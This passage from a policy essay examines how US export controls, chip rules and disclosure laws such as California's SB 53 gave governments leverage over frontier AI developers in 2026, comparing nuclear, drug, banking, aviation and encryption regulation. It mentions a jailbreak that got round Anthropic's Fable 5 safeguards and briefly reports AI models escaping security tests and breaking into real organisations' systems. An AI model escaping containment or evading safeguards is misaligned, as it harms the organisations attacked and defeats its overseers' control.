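The legal concept of an export also fits poorly when people use a model over the internet. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 online receives only its answers, not its weights or source code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that its rules don't cover.

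The government's best reply is that if a foreign developer can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation, then access to the model gives away some of the technology. But the rules on foreigners inside the United States don't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The Harvard essay argues that the possibility of distillation is no stronger a reason to restrict access.

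BIS could instead have added frontier models to its general list of controlled items. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. When officials became alarmed a year later, they had no standing rule for models and instead sent a letter to one company.

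On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick to state the legal authority and technical evidence for the controls and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters don't need the same review by other departments as export licences.

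A customer challenged the directive in court, as developers of encryption software had challenged export rules in the 1990s. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported the company's argument that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control law. The department withdrew the controls a week later, before the court could decide whether they were lawful. Courts can do little about an order that lasts 18 days, so officials can have a lot of leverage even when their legal case is weak.

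### Why Anthropic obeyed

The directive avoided most of the difficulties that regulators have with enforcement. The AI Office might need months to prove that a developer assessed a risk badly, but anyone with an account can see whether a model is still running, so a violation was almost certain to be detected. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million, the same as SB 53's maximum, as well as 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible. Anthropic had so many foreign users that it could have committed thousands of violations in an evening.

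Obeying the letter may have cost Anthropic less than the stakes suggest. The company took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of its sales depended on the two models, 18 days without them would have cost it $332 million in revenue at that rate, or about $50 million in profit at its 15% adjusted margin. The loss may have been smaller, because its sales were probably lower in June and many customers could go back to its older models. But the letter applied "until further notice", so Anthropic had to decide without knowing whether it would lose the sales for weeks or years. On the same assumptions, a year's ban would have cost $6.7 billion in revenue.

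Anthropic's compliance is unusually clear evidence that the government has leverage over release and access, because the company announced that it disagreed with the order and was obeying it anyway. But the government didn't restrict how Anthropic or OpenAI trained their next models, and neither company appears to have slowed down much. By September, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra.

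The order's ban on access by foreign staff came closest to affecting development. Foreign researchers help build Anthropic's models, and for two weeks they couldn't use the company's best ones. If the ban had lasted a year, it might have slowed research more than the lost sales did.

The method also works only while a model stays on its developer's servers. Open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain a model once its weights are public (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

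### Whether the interventions were justified

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 is the best argument for the directive. The company considers it better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model behind safeguards, so a way round them could have given those abilities to anyone with a subscription. Officials who had just learned of one such technique couldn't be sure it was minor. If they waited, an attacker might damage a bank or a power grid before any formal process had finished, whereas an unnecessary directive would deprive customers of a product for a few weeks.

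This fear began to look more reasonable in July, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations. But those models escaped from security tests, and neither the June letter nor the executive order controls such tests.

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, though, the government removed a model because of a technique that worked equally well on competing products. Those products stayed on sale, so the removal did little to hinder attackers and deprived defenders of a better tool. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers considered even its original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The new classifier closed the gap Amazon had found, but it also blocks more requests from legitimate programmers.

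The lack of published criteria is a more lasting problem. Without them, developers can't tell what to improve in a model before release, and they have more reason to stay on good terms with officials. Secrecy also makes unfair treatment hard to rule out. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect the government was targeting the company, according to Just Security. No public evidence proves this, but the department has published no standard that would show it treated Anthropic like any other company.

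Hoefer worries that one-off decisions can become a rule that nobody has debated. Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. At the same hearing, Keith Self, a Republican congressman, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. He has a point about speed, since a detailed rule written in May might not have covered the technique that alarmed officials in June. But a published rule could still set out who decides and what evidence they need.

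The directive could also discourage companies from reporting weaknesses they find in each other's models, or tempt them to report weaknesses to hurt a rival. Amazon's researchers discovered a weakness in another company's model, and the government took the model off the market.

Anthropic has proposed a scale that could reduce both problems. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily people can find the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same tasks. If the government also adopted the scale, official decisions would be more predictable. Some bills in Congress would go further by writing the approval of new models into law.

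### Chips as a chokepoint

Controls on chips can affect training itself. A frontier developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Replacing any of these suppliers would take many years and tens of billions of dollars. American export rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can block sales by TSMC as well as by Nvidia.

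Koonin argued that AI companies have nothing comparable to a bank's dependence on its charter. A Chinese developer's dependence on advanced chips comes close. Export controls on those chips therefore give the US government leverage over training by companies that its regulators couldn't otherwise reach. They give it very little leverage over training in the United States, because Anthropic and OpenAI can still buy chips at home. The controls may even help American developers by holding back foreign competitors.

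The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The policy has changed direction several times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would limit chip sales to many countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
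| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to allow H20 sales, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | It opens the way for sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25% | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

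Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 decision, mainly for chips it could no longer sell, so a licence requirement can have a large effect on even a very rich company. The later decisions show the government trading that leverage for money. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the measure used in the export rules. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to help a domestic rival such as Huawei improve. This strategic argument doesn't explain why the government should take a share of the revenue.

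### Lobbying, smuggling and rented chips

Nvidia and Microsoft pressed the Trump administration to overhaul chip export policy, while Anthropic defended the AI Diffusion Rule (Combs 2025, *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*). The administration abandoned the rule two days before it was to take effect. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but officials themselves objected that the rule would stifle American innovation. Each company's position also suited its business, since Chinese developers are potential customers for Nvidia and competitors of Anthropic.

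In the same dispute, Anthropic cited smugglers who had hidden processors in a false pregnancy belly and graphics cards among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". Anthropic's examples came from news reports about ordinary computer parts, whereas one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems for AI is about the size of a car. But people do smuggle AI chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

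At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. That is enough to train a capable model, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 chips in a single data centre in 2024. Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but does not make them useless, because a frontier developer needs a large and reliable supply.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, without importing any chips. BIS moved to restrict this in November 2026. The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

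The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that meet certain conditions. BIS will decide data-centre licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so officials have considerable discretion.

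The rule came days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The rule was the first policy response to the affair, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). Nvidia had won several decisions in 2025, but its influence didn't prevent a tighter rule once chip diversion became a public scandal.

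Enforcement will depend on BIS, which in July was seeking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. It had by then added no entities to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global. A larger budget could help BIS find companies that evade the controls, but officials would still have to decide to act against them.

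### How cheaper training weakens the controls

Chip controls become less effective as developers learn to train good models with less computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. The H800 was a version that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American controls. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff costs. V3 performed about as well as some leading American models.

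A rough calculation shows how this could affect the November rule. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, a common choice for training, a data centre at the threshold of 12 million units can perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, it needs about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the AI Act's extra duties begin. Frontier developers now use much more computation than that, so a company that stayed below the threshold could not keep up with them.

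But if better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after one year the same data centre could train an equally able model in a little over four months. After two years, it could do so in about six weeks. The rule would still limit Chinese customers to the equivalent of 750 chips, but it would not stop them from training that model.

How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, cheaper training helps American developers too, and those with more chips can use the same methods to train better models. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability from other countries, a fixed limit on computing power only delays its spread. The November rule improves on a limit on training alone because it covers most uses of the chips, so it also makes it harder to run a finished model for large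 numbers of users or AI agents. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use.

### From regulators to security agencies

The events of 2026 suggest that strategic stakes shifted leverage to security agencies more than they reduced it. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI to limit its release and asked both companies to make UK AISI wait. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described even its November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. CAISI, the civilian testing centre, supplied technical assessments, but others had the power to act on them.

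The premise about national rivalry is therefore only partly right. Concern about American competitiveness weakened the formal rules by helping to shorten the proposed review from 90 days to 30. But concern about foreign access and cyberattacks led the same administration to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after signing an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing. A developer that read only the published rules would have underestimated how much the government could make it do.

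Security agencies also have narrower aims than a general regulator. They care about hacking and what rivals can obtain, but may have little interest in whether a chatbot harms children. They can change course quickly, as the H200 and Fable 5 decisions show, so developers can't rely on any restriction lasting. Their interventions in 2026 did little to restrict what American companies do with a model before release, when a developer might first lose control of it.

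## How regulators fared in nuclear power, medicines, banking, aviation and encryption

Nuclear power, medicines, banking, aviation and encryption have also involved great wealth, and in most cases national power too. American regulators succeeded in some of these industries, failed in others, and sometimes did both in the same one, so high stakes alone are not enough to defeat regulation. Much depended on what companies needed from the regulator, who held the information, what the regulator could stop, and whether foreign rivals mattered.

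### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulation fitted the argument about high stakes well for its first two decades. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the government's nuclear programme, and in 1953 one of its commissioners warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. A 1954 law required the AEC both to promote commercial reactors and to protect the public from their hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that the AEC treated promotion as the more immediate need.

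The AEC had plenty of power, since nobody could build a reactor without its permit or run one without its licence. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The commission's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident it would be safe there. But the chairman had already accepted an invitation to the ground-breaking ceremony, and the commission granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. One commissioner who voted in favour explained that waiting might delay a very important programme. The reactor partially melted down in 1966 but released little radiation.

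The AEC also had its own laboratories, so it didn't depend entirely on companies for information. In late 1970 and early 1971 its researchers tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had drained the core. The model differed considerably from a real reactor, but the result was worrying, and the commission tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work. The commission's regulatory staff were also overstretched. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, so each person had nearly five times as much to do.

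Nuclear companies needed insurance from the government as well as a licence. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant unless the government covered more. Congress agreed in 1957 to add $500 million. The senator who sponsored the bill added requirements that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hold public hearings on every reactor and publish its advisers' safety reports. The AEC disliked these requirements but accepted them to get the insurance.

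The balance shifted in 1971, when a federal court ruled that the AEC had to assess the environmental effects of new plants itself. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, calculated that construction permits took an average of 14 months before the ruling, 40 months for applications already pending when it came, and 33 months for later ones. Reviews had started to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was only part of the cause. The threat of delay also pushed companies to comply with environmental demands. Walker and Wellock recount that companies had refused to pay for cooling towers to protect rivers from hot water, but gave in once lawsuits and postponed plants looked more expensive.

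Congress then separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). In 1978 the NRC began to station inspectors permanently at power plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which melted about half of a reactor's core, the NRC suspended new operating licences until February 1980 and increased the number of inspectors to at least two per plant. The inspectors watch control rooms, observe repairs and hear employees' concerns. To keep them independent, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff and moves them to another plant after seven years at most.

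Tougher regulation raised the cost of building reactors, but it doesn't explain the whole increase. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that the cost of building American reactors rose by a factor of about 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They also studied the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Disruptions by inspectors and other safety staff accounted for about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017. Other causes included crews standing idle while they waited for tools or materials, and a redesign that used much thicker steel.

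The delays may have made reactors somewhat safer. In Benson's data, reactors whose operating licences took 1% longer to review later had 0.4% fewer reported minor safety incidents. If the longer reviews caused the difference, doubling the review time would cut these incidents by about 24%. Benson controlled for the reactors' age and technical features but doesn't claim to have proved causation. Companies ordered no new nuclear plants for decades after 1978, partly because interest rates were high and they expected to sell less electricity. The public may not have benefited overall, because the coal plants that ran instead polluted the air.

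Soviet competition affected what the government wanted, but it didn't threaten the companies directly, because a utility in Ohio that waited three years for a permit lost no customers to a reactor in Russia. But the NRC's position still depends on politics. After presidential orders in 2025 to speed up nuclear construction, it cut direct inspection hours by about 40%, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*. The institute, which represents the industry, says the resident inspectors will stay.

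### Medicines

Nobody may sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has declared it safe and effective. In the 1950s, companies had to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling if the FDA didn't object in time. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, received an application for the sedative thalidomide, which already had approval in Canada and 20 European and African countries, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey kept asking for better evidence and never approved it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

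On 10 October 1962, President Kennedy signed a stricter law that required companies to prove a drug was effective as well as safe (FDA, *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, 2012).

The best-known account of how the FDA uses this position is *Reputation and Power*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007). He calls the agency a gatekeeper and argues that its veto gives it influence far beyond its budget. He writes that this influence extends abroad because the United States is the world's most profitable market for medicines, so companies everywhere design their research to satisfy the FDA. A foreign competitor gains nothing in America by avoiding the agency, because it needs the same approval to sell there. Carpenter adds that the agency's reputation for protecting patients and getting the science right makes companies and politicians reluctant to defy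 it.

The veto also solves much of the information problem. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to block a product based on the results. A company that wants approval has to produce the evidence, and the FDA sees the trials at roughly the same time as the company. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from their newest products, so even a rich one will soon need another approval and has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

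The FDA is much weaker once a drug is on sale. It can still change labels or remove a product, but the company no longer needs its permission to start selling. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years the makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise concludes that regulators have the most power just before a product enters the market.

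Requiring approval can also do harm, since patients may die while they wait for a drug that works. The FDA relies on fees from the companies it reviews and has to account to them for its budget, which the AI Now Institute considers a serious weakness. An agency can also lose its expertise faster than its legal authority. A former employee of the FDA's drug centre wrote in the magazine Asterisk that they had lost count of the colleagues who had recently left.

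### Banking

Banks need charters and access to the central bank, as Koonin points out, and supervisors use this dependence to obtain a lot of information. Carpenter and Ezell report that American regulators collect hundreds or thousands of indicators from each large bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022.

This system did little to control derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Companies arranged many of these contracts privately instead of trading them on an exchange. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether private derivatives needed tighter rules. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange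 Commission objected, and Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from acting. In 1999 an official working group recommended that most of these contracts stay exempt, partly because it feared the business would move abroad. Congress wrote the exemption into law in December 2000.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that the face value of private derivatives worldwide had grown from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Face value is much larger than the money at risk, but some companies had still promised far more than they could pay. The insurer AIG had guaranteed large amounts of mortgage debt through derivatives, and no regulator had required it to hold enough money in reserve. The government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

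The exemption explains only part of the failure. The inquiry found that regulators had the power to protect the financial system but in many areas chose not to use it. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators also ran stress tests before 2008, but that none assumed a fall in house prices severe enough to cause the crisis that followed. In 2010 Congress brought most private derivatives under regulation.

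### Aviation

An aircraft maker can't deliver a new type of airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA therefore has much the same power to stop a product as the FDA, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them.

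Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model. It wanted airlines to switch to the new aircraft without expensive pilot training. According to the House of Representatives transportation committee's September 2020 report, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing later admitted in a legal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. The specialists had allowed Boeing to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

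Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases MCAS had forced the nose down. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The American grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing billions of dollars.

The FAA could have withheld the certificate, but its officials didn't know enough about MCAS to see a reason to do so. Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a motive to hurry, although Airbus also needed FAA approval to sell to American airlines. Foreign regulators made the system safer by acting when the FAA hesitated. The FAA has since used its power more readily. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited production to 38 a month until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control.

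### Encryption

In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a weapon, because it could hide foreign messages from the country's intelligence services. Companies could sell it freely at home but needed a licence to export it, and the government usually allowed exports of ordinary software only with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each further bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers.

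The export controls changed what companies sold. American firms shipped weakened versions of their software abroad for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-strength keys. But the controls couldn't keep strong encryption inside the United States. The mathematics was public, and people could export a printed book without a licence. Phil Zimmermann published the code of his encryption program, PGP, as a book, and volunteers abroad scanned a later edition back into a computer. Foreign companies also supplied encryption products, and a George Washington University survey counted 805 products from 35 other countries by 1999.

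Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, also challenged the government in court. He had written an encryption program and wanted to post it on the internet, but the export rules required him to get a licence and register as an arms dealer first. A federal judge ruled that computer code is a form of speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive export list. SAN (2026), a news outlet, credits the ruling with prompting this decision, although software companies had also been lobbying against the controls. An appeals court found the restrictions unconstitutional in 1999, then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules further before the court could decide.

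### Temptations that people resisted

Technologies that people chose not to pursue provide another argument against the inevitability of AI development. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its aim is to learn when such concerns can overcome large incentives.

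Plausible examples of technologies being delayed or given up include human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have produced covid vaccines sooner, but Britain approved the first one for covid only in February 2021, when vaccines were already in use. Chemical companies gave up CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, under a 1987 treaty. Governments have also given up strategic technologies. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to.

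These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so they kept part of their market. The United States did restrain its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons and then secretly expanded its own.

Selection is a more general problem. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for promising examples. Suppose it found 20 genuine cases of restraint. People would have resisted half of all tempting technologies if there had been 40, but only one in a hundred if there had been 2,000, and a list of successes doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The list could also omit many successes, because people soon forget a technology that nobody developed. It is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but not to show how likely restraint is for AI.

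The five industries are also a selected group, since they are famous for their regulators. Comparisons within an industry are more reliable because the product and many of the companies stay the same. One can compare the AEC with the NRC, or the FDA's power before a drug goes on sale with its power afterwards.

### What gave regulators leverage

| Industry | What companies needed | Who held the information | What the regulator could stop | Role of foreign rivals |
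|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A permit to build and a licence to operate | Companies and government laboratories | Construction and operation | Made the government keener to promote reactors |
| Medicines | Approval of each new drug | Companies, which had to test and report | Sale | Needed the same approval |
| Derivatives before 2008 | Nothing for most private contracts | Trading companies | Very little | Officials feared losing business to them |
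| Aviation | A certificate for each type of aircraft | Mainly Boeing | Delivery, flight and production | Hurried Boeing, but needed the same certificate |
| Encryption | A licence to export | Anyone who understood the public research | Official exports, but not copying | Sold similar products |

Regulators had the most leverage when a company needed their permission before it could earn anything, and would need it again for its next product. A refusal then kept the company out of the whole market and did the regulator little harm. But the regulator also needed independent evidence and a reason to act on it. The AEC could withhold permission and had evidence about emergency cooling, but it wanted reactors built. The FAA could also withhold permission and had less of a conflict of interest, but it knew too little about MCAS.

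Foreign competition weakened regulators most where customers could get the same product abroad, as with encryption, or where officials believed they could, as with derivatives. It weakened them less where foreign companies had to meet the same standard to sell to Americans. The value of the industry doesn't explain the difference, since airliners and medicines are worth far more than 1990s encryption software.

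### Which of these features frontier AI has

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped the FDA. It has few developers, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies supplying computing power could help regulators detect new training runs. Developers also release new models every few months, so they have to deal with the same officials repeatedly. A rule on access to the American or European market can bind foreign developers as well as domestic ones.

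No US law requires approval before a frontier model goes on sale, but in the summer of 2026 officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued in July that the government might have created an "FDA for AI" without saying so. But nobody outside the process knew what would make a model safe enough to release, whereas drug companies know what the FDA expects of them.

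Frontier AI also lacks reliable tests. Doctors know that a drug may damage the liver, and they can measure how often it does. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can't yet list everything that might go wrong with a frontier model, let alone assign probabilities. A model is also harder to define than a drug, which is a particular molecule, because a customer can retrain the model or connect it to new tools after approval. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style approval suits particular uses of AI better than the underlying models, for which financial regulation may be a more useful guide.

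Approval before sale would also miss some of the danger. A drug that fails approval seldom hurts anyone, but an unreleased AI model could do harm if someone stole it or its developer used it internally. Nuclear regulation fits this problem better because a company needs one permit before building a reactor and another before operating it.

The other safeguards around medicines are less developed in AI. Even after the FDA approves a drug, doctors can refuse to prescribe it and insurers can refuse to pay for it. Few independent professionals have similar control over whether a frontier developer's models reach users. Insurance could become more important. Anthropic has warned that damages from a catastrophe might be too large to insure, a problem the nuclear industry also faced in the 1950s. If developers ask the government to cover that risk, legislators could demand something in return, as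 they did in 1957.

American AI policy bears a worrying resemblance to the AEC's in that the government wants both to win a technological race and to judge whether the products are safe. CAISI must now protect American companies from foreign regulation as well as test their models. Developers hold most of the information about those models, as Boeing did about MCAS, and often help design the tests.

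Open-weight models are most like encryption, since anyone can copy them across a border. Training a new frontier model is different because it takes scarce chips as well as published mathematics. Free-speech law may also protect models less than it protected Bernstein's program. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor cited by SAN, sees no reason to automatically treat distributing a model's weights as speech. No court has settled the question, and the customer who sued over the Fable 5 order relied on export law rather than free-speech law.

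Regulators in these industries gained many of their stronger powers only after a disaster. Congress tightened drug law after thalidomide, brought derivatives under regulation after the financial crisis, and passed a new aircraft certification law after the 737 MAX crashes. In each case the regulator could still act on the product itself. The FAA grounded every 737 MAX in the country within days of the second crash, but no regulator could recall a dangerous AI model once thousands of people had downloaded its weights.

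## Whether disclosure duties change what frontier developers do

Unlike the FDA with new drugs, California cannot block the release of a frontier model. Supporters of SB 53 and other modest rules argue that disclosure can still influence frontier development, because outsiders can check a company's promises and courts can punish it for breaking them.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

1. A developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them.
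2. It publishes these decisions, so researchers, customers and competitors can compare them with what other developers promise.
3. The law obliges the developer to follow its own document.
4. The developer has to report serious incidents, and the state can punish false statements about risk.
5. Employees who see a breach can report it, and the law protects them from retaliation.
6. Courts, investors and lawmakers use the resulting record to sue, sell shares or write stricter rules.

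California's Attorney General only has to show that a developer did something different from what it said it would do, which is easier than proving that its safety measures were inadequate. But the developer chooses what to write, so it can avoid a breach by promising very little.

### What SB 53 requires

The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a general model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

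A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

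A large developer's safety framework must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't say where the thresholds should be, or that outsiders must test anything. Large developers have these further duties:

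- **Updates:** review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- **Transparency report:** by the time of a new model's release, publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
- **Incidents:** report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
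- **Internal use:** every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- **Honesty:** make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, avoid false statements about risk and publish a simpler transparency report, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

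The law protects whistleblowers only if they are staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

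Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53. It offers less help if the engineer sees something dangerous but legal, which is likely because the rules leave so much to the developer.

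### The EU Code's safety chapter

The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, who are expected to produce a framework much like the one California requires. They are expected to disclose more to regulators than they would under California's rules, but less to the public.

| | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the Code |
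|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 |
| Main recipient of the framework | The public | The AI Office |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| After a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Send the update within five business days, with a changelog saying how and why it changed |
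| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Two to 15 days depending on the harm, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Alibaba and ByteDance are not on the list, and Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter and considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business.

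A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice is still bound by the AI Act. It can demonstrate compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A signature is therefore weak evidence of regulators' leverage, because it may only show that the company found the Code the easiest way to meet duties it already had.

### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

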